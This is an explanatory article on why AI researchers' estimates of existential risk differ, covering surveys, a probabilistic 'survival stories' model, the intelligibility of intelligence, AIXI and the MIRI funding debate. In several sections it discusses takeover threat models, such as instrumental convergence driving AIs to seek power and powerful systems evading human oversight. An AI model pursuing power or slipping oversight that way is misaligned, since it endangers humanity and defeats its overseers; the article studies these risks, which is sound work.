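# Why AI researchers disagree about existential risk, and whether the tractability of general intelligence explains it

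## The disagreement and three meanings of tractability

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers informally call a person's estimate of that chance their p(doom). The debate is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can learn and solve problems across very many domains at about the human level, and superintelligence, meaning a machine far above that level. Among people who build or study AI, estimates of the risk run from near zero to near certainty. One proposed explanation is that they disagree about tractability, roughly how hard general intelligence is to build and to reason about. The word covers several questions, so a person can consider general intelligence tractable in one sense but not in another.

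### The spread of estimates

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) lists some of the best-known estimates. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has put the chance of doom at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, regards any figure as a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust"; *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives his estimate as under 0.01%. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, puts the chance at 10% to 20%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10% to 25% for a catastrophic outcome. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on AI alignment (giving AI systems goals compatible with human ones), put the odds of extinction within the next decade at over 10%.

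Surveys reach people who are less famous and less likely to have taken a public position. In 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70%. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high figures. Wording made little difference to the median, which was 5% for three of the survey's four versions of the question and 10% for the other, according to the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey.

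The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more recent medians from a standing panel of AI experts, surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. Hubinger spoke of extinction within ten years, the 2023 question had no deadline and included disempowerment, and the 2026 panel considered mass death. These differences must explain some of the apparent disagreement, but not most of it, since the range from 0% to 70% comes from one wording of one question. The figures are also imprecise. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". That is a good reason to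 ignore the gap between 10% and 20%, but not the gap between 0.01% and 99.99%.

A researcher's estimate of existential risk also doesn't show what worries them most. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* asked over 4,000 researchers the open question "What worries you most about AI?", and existential threat was not the main answer. Someone who thinks extinction is 5% likely can still name another harm first because it seems nearer or more certain.

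### The argument for existential risk and where it can fail

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), reduce the case for existential risk to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. By "extremely powerful" they mean capable of threatening human survival. They count as destruction not only extinction but also a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and they sort the ways this could happen into four "survival stories":

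- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research, so nobody builds such systems.
- Alignment: powerful systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some powerful systems do have that aim, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Each story has difficulties. Defenders of a technical plateau argue that larger language models will not learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human text to train them on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that these obstacles may matter for decades but are unlikely to matter over the millennia they have in mind. They add that a ceiling near the human level would not guarantee safety, because millions of human-level AIs in charge of weapons and large parts of the economy could still be dangerous. A ban would have to overcome commercial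 incentives and a race in which no competitor gains by stopping alone.

An AI could be merely indifferent to people and still count as aligned, so alignment is a weaker requirement than it may seem. The main objection is *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that almost any goal gives an agent reason to acquire resources and power, which would bring it into conflict with humans. In a commentary on the article, Rory Svarc doubted that destructive conflict follows from this reasoning. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues questioned whether humanity could deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself.

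One objection to relying on oversight is that small risks add up. If overseers face an independent 0.1% chance of fatal failure every year, humanity has about a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years. This calculation assumes that the yearly risk stays constant. If safety methods improve fast enough, the total risk can remain small, so the objection also depends on new dangers repeatedly arising faster than safety methods can handle them.

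Cappelen and colleagues turn the taxonomy into a formula. Let *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* be the chances that technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight save humanity, each on the supposition that the earlier ones have failed. Then

P(doom) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

They work through several imagined forecasters:

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
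|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each of the four safeguards is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, so the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times as high (9 × 9 × 9 × 9). Smaller disagreements about each safeguard can therefore multiply into a huge gap in p(doom). Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's confidence unreasonable and argue for a risk of at least 5%. But their percentages are illustrations, and the formula only shows what a person must believe to reach a given total.

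It also treats low and high estimates differently. Someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will never become powerful enough arrives at a p(doom) of 0.01% or less without any opinion about alignment or oversight. Yampolskiy's p(doom) of 99.99% requires all four safeguards to fail almost certainly. So the belief that general intelligence is infeasible could by itself explain a very low estimate, but someone who thinks it is feasible still has three more questions to settle. LeCun's low estimate does not seem to rest on infeasibility, since *The Economics of p(doom)* lists it under the scenario "We Just Won't Build Unfriendly AI".

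### Can general intelligence be built with feasible computation?

This question is the closest to what computer scientists mean by tractability. They judge a method by how the number of steps it takes grows with *n*, the size of the problem. A method runs in polynomial time if it never needs more than *C* × *n*<sup>*k*</sup> steps, for some fixed numbers *C* and *k*. A problem is computationally tractable if some method solves it within a limit of this form on both time and memory. For *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*<sup>3</sup> steps needs a million of them, which a computer performing a billion steps per second finishes in a thousandth of a second. A method that takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps would take the same computer about 40 trillion years.

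The class NP consists of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. One example is whether some route through a list of cities is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Such a route may be hard to find, but a computer can easily check one by adding up its length. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for all of them. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

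This kind of hardness is about the worst case, the hardest instance of a given size. Instances that come up in practice may be much easier. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is NP-hard, yet software finds the best route on many maps with thousands of cities. When an exact answer would take too long to compute, people and programs use a heuristic, a rule of thumb that often works but isn't guaranteed to. For example, always going to the nearest unvisited city usually gives a tolerable route. So even if a task is proved NP-hard, a machine might still do it well enough to be useful or dangerous.

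Feasibility bears on the premise that AI will become extremely powerful, because if general intelligence is infeasible, AI will reach a technical plateau. Feasibility depends on the cost of running a generally intelligent system and the cost of finding one, whether by design or by training. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI that costs at most five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster (a person with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term world events) both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. So at least the typical members of these two groups disagree little about feasibility.

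### Does it follow from a few simple principles?

The alternative is that general intelligence is a large collection of special-purpose tricks. The *intelligibility of intelligence* is the degree to which efficient general intelligence follows from simple principles. A 2010 paper proposed it as one factor that can usefully constrain models of how AI will develop. Intelligibility is independent of feasibility. Trying every possible plan and keeping the best is a very simple method, but with *n* yes-or-no choices it means examining 2 to the power *n* plans. Conversely, a collection of heuristics may need little computation even if no elegant theory explains it.

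Intelligibility affects the argument for risk mainly through speed. If a few principles are enough to explain intelligence, a single discovery might raise a machine's ability in many domains at once. That would leave less time for accidents that might frighten governments into a ban, and overseers would face a system unlike any they had tested. If intelligence consists of many tricks, developers are more likely to add abilities piece by piece and meet the dangers one at a time. But intelligibility could also reduce the risk, since a machine that works on simple principles might be easier to analyse and therefore to align.

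A related doubt is whether "more intelligent" refers to a single quantity. Cappelen and colleagues discuss the objection, which they take from the philosopher David Chalmers, that learning, reasoning, language and creativity may not combine into one scale on which a machine could surpass humans overall. They counter it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's observation that a mind with ordinary human thoughts that ran a trillion times faster would be superintelligent in a clear sense.

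### Can general argument foresee the dangers?

This meaning concerns what people can learn from general arguments, rather than the machines themselves. A general argument is a chain of theoretical steps from the nature of intelligence or goals to a conclusion about future AI. The standard example is instrumental convergence, the argument from the nature of goals that machines would seek power. If such arguments are reliable, people can know a good deal about systems that nobody has built. The premise that powerful AI would destroy humanity gets most of its support from these arguments, so someone who doubts them can accept that AGI is feasible, and even simple, and still give that premise little weight.

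Many sceptics prefer to start from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. No technology has yet wiped out humanity, so their estimate starts low and rises only with specific evidence. But the estimate depends on which kind of event they choose. Comparing AI with earlier technologies is much more reassuring than comparing it with species that met a more capable competitor, and we cannot tell from history which category AI belongs in.

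General arguments have a different weakness. If an argument has ten steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that all of them hold is only 35%. A vague term in the middle can also invalidate the argument without anyone noticing. Cappelen and colleagues answer that optimistic scenarios also depend on unexamined steps, which optimists should have to defend. In practice, people mix the two methods. For example, Cappelen and colleagues use precedent to judge the chances of a ban, noting that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, whereas cars kill over a million people a year and remain legal.

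### When a belief explains the disagreement

A view on tractability explains the disagreement about risk only if it meets three conditions. First, the two sides must differ on it. Second, the difference must correlate with their risk estimates in the expected direction. For example, people who think general intelligence is feasible should tend to give higher risk estimates than people who do not. Third, changing the view must change the estimate, which makes the view a *crux*. A belief can meet the first two conditions but not the third, for instance when people adopt a theory of intelligence because it suits how worried they already were.

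The median expert on the 2026 panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% assuming slow AI progress and 10% assuming rapid progress, so these experts do think the pace of AI affects the risk. But we can't tell from the medians whether worried and unworried experts expect a different pace, and individual estimates differ by much more than a factor of five.

One alternative to the tractability explanation is that low risk estimates come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found that many AI experts have had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. If unfamiliarity is the cause, hearing the arguments should narrow the disagreement.

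Forecasters' values can affect what they count as doom. Suppose that people upload themselves into computers and merge with AI, or that AI rules the Earth and leaves humans to live in something like a wildlife refuge. Two forecasters could agree on the probability of each outcome and still report very different probabilities of doom, because only one of them regards these outcomes as catastrophes.

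Group membership may also explain some of the disagreement, since people tend to share the opinions of those around them. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard University, the audience's median estimate before the talks was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% in the 2023 survey of researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection, and partly to differences in the question and the two years or more between the surveys. Worried people do gather, but the comparison does not show whether gathering makes them more worried.

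Financial incentives may also affect what people say about the risk. Hubinger's warning came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and some critics took it for "fear marketing", though Axios pointed out that influential figures in AI had said similar things for years. A company with a product to sell also has reason to play down its dangers. These incentives may explain why someone speaks up or keeps quiet, but not why that person estimates the risk at 10% instead of 1%.

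## A 2010 proposal that the simplicity of intelligence divides forecasters

In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár (2010) proposed that many disputes about the future of AI come partly from different estimates of how intelligible intelligence is. Two of the three worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Their explanation of the disagreement is a hypothesis, and they did not ask any forecasters what they believed. In the conference paper, which is a few pages long, they also gave some evidence on which side is right.

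They place John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, at one extreme. He said that human-level AI might take "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays and .3 Manhattan Projects", with the conceptual breakthroughs coming first. At the other extreme is the view, which they associate with the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that the mind is a Swiss army knife of solutions to particular problems our ancestors faced.

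### The predictions

The more intelligible intelligence is, the more Salamon and colleagues expect that:

- human-level AI will come from a conceptual breakthrough, and not from gradually adding hardware or special-purpose tricks;
- it will therefore arrive with little warning;
- if neuroscience leads the way, researchers will learn enough to build a brain-inspired AI before they can copy a whole brain into a computer;
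- superhuman AIs will be much better than people at designing still more powerful AIs;
- AI may therefore improve quite suddenly once it passes the human level;
- people may be able to understand intelligence well enough to build powerful AIs that are transparent and demonstrably safe.

According to the 2010 proposal, if intelligence is less intelligible, progress will probably be gradual and produce black-box systems, whose inner workings nobody understands. Engineers would copy heuristics from the brain, because repeating evolution's search for a brain design would take too much computation. The resulting systems would be too complicated for anyone to prove them safe or plan in advance how to control them.

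If intelligence rests on a simple idea, sudden progress is plausible but not certain, because the idea might need enormous amounts of hardware before it works well. Progress would then be as gradual as the growth of computing power.

### Universal induction and AIXI

Salamon and colleagues' first theoretical evidence about learning is that simple, fully general learning methods exist if computation is unlimited. The best known is *universal induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Suppose a machine must predict the digit that follows 0101010101. It takes every program whose output begins with those digits and gives each a weight of 2<sup>−*L*</sup>, where *L* is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. It then compares the total weight of the programs that print 0 next with the total for those that print 1. "Repeat 01 forever" is a short program, and it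 has about a million times the weight of a program that is 20 bits longer and breaks the pattern. If a computable process generates the data, the predictions eventually become as good as those of someone who knew the process from the start.

Marcus Hutter extended this idea from prediction to action in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected total reward. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the same weighting, though AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment.

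Methods like universal induction fit easily into 100 lines of Python, which Salamon and colleagues take as a sign that AI design has at least some intelligible structure. The main limitation they point out is that these methods need infinite computing power, so the methods don't show whether an equally general method could run on real hardware, or whether it would be simple. AIXI is incomputable, meaning that no program can carry it out exactly, however long it runs.

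The simplicity of universal induction also depends on the programming language, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Switching languages changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount, which stops mattering as the data grow without limit. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that this amount can be so large that no guarantee for finite data holds in every language. The problem is worse for AIXI, because an agent with a bad initial bias may never try the actions that would correct it. Leike and Hutter gave examples in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) of weightings that make AIXI misbehave drastically. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that no computable approximation behaves like the ideal version in the long run. So universal induction proves that a general learner can have a short description,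 but not that the description contains everything a useful learner needs.

### Hutter's nearly optimal algorithm

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, described a general problem-solver that a real computer could run, at least in principle. It starts with a precise specification of a problem, such as a correct but slow program for solving it, and does three things at once:

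1. It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs, looking for ones which show that some other program always gives the same answers within a stated time limit.
2. It spends another 10% calculating those limits for the input at hand, to find the program with the lowest one.
3. It spends the remaining 80% running the best program found so far, doubling the number of steps it allows on each attempt.

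Let *p* be any program that provably solves the problem, and let *t*(*x*) be its provable time limit on input *x*. Hutter proved that the algorithm's running time on *x* is at most

5 × *t*(*x*) + *d* × (the time needed to calculate *t*(*x*)) + *c*,

where *d* and *c* depend on *p* but not on *x*. Salamon and colleagues mention the factor of five and the constant *c*, but leave out the middle term. It is often minor for large inputs, because many time limits are quick to calculate.

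Hutter's example is multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers. The usual method takes about 2*n*<sup>3</sup> steps, and Hutter did not know whether a method existed that took only about *n*<sup>2</sup> log *n*. If one exists and can be proved to work, Hutter's algorithm is at most about five times slower than that method on large enough tables, even if nobody ever discovers it.

But "large enough" can be extremely large, because the constant *c* grows exponentially with the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters, *c* is more than 10<sup>300</sup> steps. Hutter also acknowledges that the theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems. Most of what we want from general intelligence, such as running a company or comforting a friend, has no specification from which to prove anything. The theorem shows that one short method can eventually compete with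 every specialised method on well-defined problems, but not that a short method can be efficient on problems of ordinary size.

### The No Free Lunch theorems

These theorems seem to point the other way. Imagine a program that has seen 1,000 photographs labelled "cat" or "not cat" and must label a new one. If every possible assignment of labels is equally likely, the new photograph is labelled "cat" in exactly half of the assignments that fit the first 1,000, so the old labels don't help the program predict the new one. Averaged over all possible assignments, every learning method is right 50% of the time on examples it has not seen.

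Salamon and colleagues conclude that one learning method can beat another only if its guesses suit the world it is in. This raises the question of how much human success comes from special tuning to our surroundings. But they also argue that if some general intelligence is useful for many tasks, those tasks must share regularities it can exploit.

The theorems do not rule out general learning, because real-world data is far from randomly labelled. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this precise using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself, but real datasets compress very well. In one experiment, they rearranged tables of data on subjects such as airline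 delays into images and fed them to vision neural networks. The networks still learned patterns that held for new data, even though the tables had no visual structure. The language model GPT-3 also favoured simple number sequences, as did untrained language models with random weights.

This is some of the best evidence for intelligibility, since it suggests that one general preference for simplicity is useful in very different domains. It doesn't show that the preference is enough for general intelligence. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) argue in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* that many standard learning algorithms also need a model as input, which supplies a bias, and that we can justify them only relative to that model. This *inductive bias* is also central to the rebuttal of a claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data.

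### Blum's speedup theorem

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program. For every program that solves such a problem, there is another that solves it much faster on all but a finite number of inputs. Hutter's algorithm does not contradict the theorem, because it considers only programs that come with a proof of correctness and a time limit.

Salamon and colleagues infer that every procedure for speeding up other computations has limits. They connect this with Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, and suggest that for some physical processes the fastest known way to predict the outcome may always be to let the process run. The connection with Blum is loose, because a problem for which a faster program always exists is different from a process that allows no shortcut. At most, the argument is evidence that no finite mind can predict everything. McCarthy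 and the Swiss-army-knife theorists could both accept that, so it does little to settle their dispute.

### Evidence from animals, culture and AI

The theorems concern unlimited computation or all conceivable problems, but the dispute is about efficient methods in our world. Salamon and colleagues therefore also look at how hard it was for evolution to produce intelligence. If intelligence is intelligible, evolution might make an animal smarter by adding more of the same brain tissue, as engineers speed up a parallel computer by adding circuits. Each improvement would need new information if intelligence is instead a collection of tricks. They compare such a collection to the Manhattan phone book, where no simple edit to the first half will produce the numbers in the second.

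They cite studies in which brain size correlated with intelligence among humans, among rats and across species. They also note that complex learning evolved separately in octopuses and their relatives, crows, parrots, elephants and primates, which suggests that it evolves fairly easily once an animal has a simple nervous system. Both findings are evidence for intelligibility, but neither is decisive. A bigger brain may simply store more of what the animal learns, which would show that its way of learning works at larger sizes but not that its skills follow from a few principles.

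Some of Salamon and colleagues' evidence is less favourable to the idea that intelligence is simple. The first nervous systems may have required a very unlikely coincidence, which we would not notice because only creatures with nervous systems can ask how they arose. People are also excellent at old tasks such as seeing and navigating but poor at long mental arithmetic, which suggests that specific abilities evolve more easily than general ones. The evidence from human culture is mixed. Simple ideas such as the scientific method and market economics made whole societies more capable, but so did the accumulation of particular inventions such as potato farming and plastics. In AI, they cite both general methods such as Bayesian networks, which represent how probabilities depend on each other, and special tricks such as Google's PageRank.

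They conclude that the evidence and the theory together "weakly suggest" that AI design is relatively intelligible and that AI may therefore take off relatively abruptly. They call the evidence "extremely preliminary", which seems right.

### Why intelligibility could raise or lower the risk

If Salamon and colleagues are right about the consequences, high intelligibility is both dangerous and helpful, because it makes both sudden growth and provable safety more likely. In Cappelen and colleagues' formula, these effects could cancel out. Their moderate optimist has a p(doom) of 6.25%. If this person became convinced that intelligence is highly intelligible, expected sudden progress as a result, and so lowered the chances of a cultural plateau and of oversight from 50% to 25% each, p(doom) would rise to about 14%. If the person also raised the chance of alignment from 50% to 80%, it would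 fall to 5.6%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two people can agree completely about intelligibility and still disagree about whether it raises or lowers the risk.

A proof of safety helps only if researchers finish it before someone builds the dangerous system, and a sudden breakthrough makes that harder. So we may be able to infer a lot about how a forecaster expects AI to develop from their view on intelligibility, but not whether their p(doom) will be high or low.

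### Simple training, opaque models

The scheme does not clearly account for modern AI, in which a simple program can produce a complex system. Developers of a language model write a training program that repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve, instead of writing the model's abilities by hand. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training it consists of millions of weights that nobody knows how to read. They argue that this is because most of the information comes from the world, which is full of arbitrary details. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, but they could not work this out from any general principle.

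They also point out that three rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe without ever losing, but nobody has found a compact set of rules for playing Go as well as the best programs. They expect a system that is good at many such tasks to be even harder to summarise.

So the method for producing intelligence can be simple even when the resulting system is not. Salamon and colleagues did not separate the two. They assumed that simple principles would produce transparent designs, and they listed black boxes among the signs of low intelligibility. Genewein and colleagues draw a related distinction, saying that AIXI should be compared to a network design together with its training algorithm, not to a trained model.

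Progress so far does not fit either set of predictions neatly. One general recipe has replaced many specialised programs, as McCarthy's side would expect. But the pace has been closer to the gradual path. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the last decade. They attribute most of the gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small improvements rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Opacity has not prevented these systems from doing difficult intellectual work, including constructing a proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. Whether progress will become sudden beyond the human level is still open. Genewein and colleagues think AI that improves AI could lead to explosive growth,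 to a fairly quick levelling off, or to anything in between.

Even the short training program is hard to understand, because knowing what the code does doesn't explain why it works so well. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that developers still find their methods largely by trial and error, but argue that a mathematical theory of training is emerging. Researchers can measure every weight at every step, and some overall quantities follow simple laws, just as the temperature and pressure of a gas do even though nobody tracks each molecule. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this analogy works for brains, since gas atoms are interchangeable and brain cells may each be unique. Simon and colleagues hope the theory will provide foundations for AI safety. A theory of averages could make training more predictable, but proving that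 a particular model has safe goals would probably require much more detail.

Some researchers still expect the breakthrough that the 2010 paper described. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that the brain's learning algorithm must be fairly simple because it fits into a small genome, and that this one design enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes guesses that human-level AI could eventually run on a single gaming graphics card or similar hardware, and expects it to arrive suddenly and be badly misaligned unless there is a technical breakthrough. One reader objected that several different network designs now perform about as well as the transformer, which suggests that most gains come from scale. In this exchange, at least, the belief that intelligence is simple accompanies the belief that it will arrive suddenly. But Byrnes believes in a simple core without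 having much confidence in provable safety.

### Yudkowsky's views in 2002 and 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about AI, once argued strongly against a simple theory of intelligence. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), he called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles" and described the mind as many specialised parts that depend on each other. He blamed AI's earlier failures on "physics envy", the search for one process that would explain everything. Yet he also wrote that AIs have a fundamental advantage in improving themselves. This fits poorly with the 2010 proposal, which associates complexity with gradual progress.

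Yudkowsky later changed his position. In an essay on the site Read the Sequences, he recalled that in 2001 he "didn't think there were mathematical laws of intelligence", and called this "my best and worst mistake".

In *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people could in principle understand intelligence. They give four reasons:

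- Scientists have often been wrong to declare something beyond understanding. Lord Kelvin, for example, still believed in 1903 that life required a special "vital principle".
- Intelligence has regularities. Roughly the same genes that produced brains able to make stone handaxes also produced brains able to design nuclear reactors.
- There must be a level of explanation between single neurons and everyday psychology that science has not yet found. Some people with amnesia repeat the same joke word for word, which suggests a stable calculation that someone could describe.
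- Researchers already understand part of the subject, including universal induction's definition of a simple hypothesis and the whole of Deep Blue, the hand-written program that played superhuman chess.

The second reason is good evidence that human intelligence is general, but a set of many cooperating parts could be general too, as Yudkowsky himself believed in 2002. The fourth depends on how much we can learn about real minds from an idealised theory, which Richard Ngo questioned in a 2018 essay. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* that nobody has a mature formal theory of what makes one mind more general than another.

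The two positions conflict less than they appear to. In 2002 Yudkowsky denied that intelligence has a single simple explanation, and in 2025 he and Soares said that it can be understood. Mechanics understand car engines, even though an engine has many parts and no single secret. Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish intelligence in general from the systems that companies now train. They accept that ChatGPT may have no short, complete description and could remain hard to understand even after decades of study. They compare this with fire, which chemists understand and know how to control even though nobody can predict where each ember will fly.

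They add that their main argument for danger does not depend on any of this, because a superintelligence that nobody could ever understand could still kill everyone. They think intelligibility matters mainly for what humanity should do after it stops the race to build superintelligence, since a mature science of intelligence might make alignment possible. So by their account, changing their minds about intelligibility would affect their hopes for a solution much more than their estimate of the danger from the current race.

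## The dispute over whether rationality has a precise theory

People who fund AI safety research have a practical reason to care whether intelligence follows from simple principles. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent years on the mathematics of idealised agents, and critics doubted that its theories would ever apply to real machines.

MIRI called this work "highly reliable agent designs". According to the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, its aim is to learn how to design agents that reason well and behave as intended in situations their programmers never imagined. Hutter's AIXI can't serve as a model for this because it assumes that the agent is separate from its environment and has unlimited computing power. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) explains that MIRI wanted to avoid such simplifying assumptions. For example, an agent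 with limited computing power can know all the rules of arithmetic without knowing the trillionth digit of pi. Until it calculates that digit, it needs a sensible probability for each possible value, but standard probability theory treats every logical consequence of what the agent knows as already certain. MIRI also studied how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice, and how it could trust a more powerful successor that it cannot simulate.

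### Dewey's assessment and Soares's response

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI despite strong reservations about its research. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016) reports a consensus that the work was unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Daniel Dewey, who led the funder's work on technical AI safety, explained the doubts at length in 2017.

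Dewey agreed with much of MIRI's case. Advanced AI would have a huge impact, people might be unable to intervene once it was powerful enough, and some design mistakes would be catastrophic. MIRI inferred that developers need a satisfying account of how an AI should reason, or they will make such mistakes. Dewey doubted that MIRI's kind of theory would provide one, for three main reasons:

- Dewey knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a real one. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers said that AIXI had inspired their work, but MIRI was claiming much more than inspiration.
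- Few AI researchers outside MIRI were enthusiastic. The funder had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student, as well as its own advisers, to review five of MIRI's papers, and most saw little potential in them for reducing risk.
- Training AI to reason from human examples and feedback looked more promising. If people approved of each step in a system's reasoning, it could reach a very harmful decision only through steps they had endorsed.

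Dewey gave a 20% chance that a mature version of MIRI's research would significantly help people build aligned AI if little other alignment research were done. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for the alternatives. He still favoured some funding, because few others would pay for the work and MIRI's researchers had a good record of thinking about AI risk.

The lack of enthusiasm is weaker evidence than it seems, as Dewey partly recognised. Dewey thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance in philosophy, yet few professional philosophers had taken it up, probably because MIRI works outside universities and writes differently from academics. Dewey doubted that this also explained the AI researchers' reaction, since the reviewers generally seemed to understand the papers.

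Nate Soares of MIRI replied that developers would not need a bug-free design. The danger, he said, was an early choice that looks minor but makes the finished system very hard to align. He compared this to the decision in the early 1970s to mark the end of text in the C programming language with a special character instead of storing its length, which still causes security holes. If a careful team failed, Soares expected that its system would most likely not work at all, or that the team would see it was misaligned but be unable to fix it in time.

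Soares also had a more modest kind of usefulness in mind than Dewey did. Bayesian probability helps people design and justify machine-learning methods, even though nobody derives a whole AI system from it. He thought a good theory of logical uncertainty might help in the same way. Soares was unsure whether he and Dewey had misunderstood each other or disagreed about how much such theory helps engineers.

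Soon afterwards Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more money. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, and Open Philanthropy (2019) added about $2.65 million over two. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) quotes one reason for the funding, which was that an outstanding machine-learning researcher had very positively reviewed MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for giving probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. The review was evidence that MIRI did good mathematics, but even a brilliant theory of ideal reasoning may not apply to a neural network.

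### Momentum or fitness?

In September 2018 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, named the supporters' outlook "realism about rationality". He contrasted momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact theory. It is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is indispensable in biology, but nobody can write a simple equation that gives an organism's fitness from its traits, because the answer depends on its whole body, genes and environment. Realists about rationality think intelligence is more like momentum. Ngo, who had not yet read the 2010 paper on the intelligibility of intelligence, thought it was more like fitness.

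According to Ngo, realism makes these ideas seem natural:

- A simple but powerful theory describes human intelligence, or intelligence in general. (Ngo did not count brute-force methods such as AIXI.)
- There is an ideal theory of how to make decisions.
- AGI will very likely be an agent, meaning roughly a system that pursues goals.
- Turing machines and Kolmogorov complexity are fundamental to the theory of knowledge.
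- A given body of evidence justifies one objectively correct degree of belief, even for a thinker with limited computing power.
- Aumann's theorem, which implies that ideal reasoners with the same starting beliefs cannot knowingly disagree, is relevant to real people.
- Morality resembles mathematics, in that some kinds of moral reasoning are simply correct.
- It roughly makes sense to ask what humanity would want after an idealised process of reflection, and the answer depends little on arbitrary details of that process.
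- Contradictory beliefs or preferences are very bad, even when they have no obvious harmful consequences.

Ngo's list describes an outlook, which makes it hard to refute. He did not say that all the claims on it are false, or that a realist must hold them all. Someone could easily believe in an ideal decision theory and still think that morality is a matter of taste.

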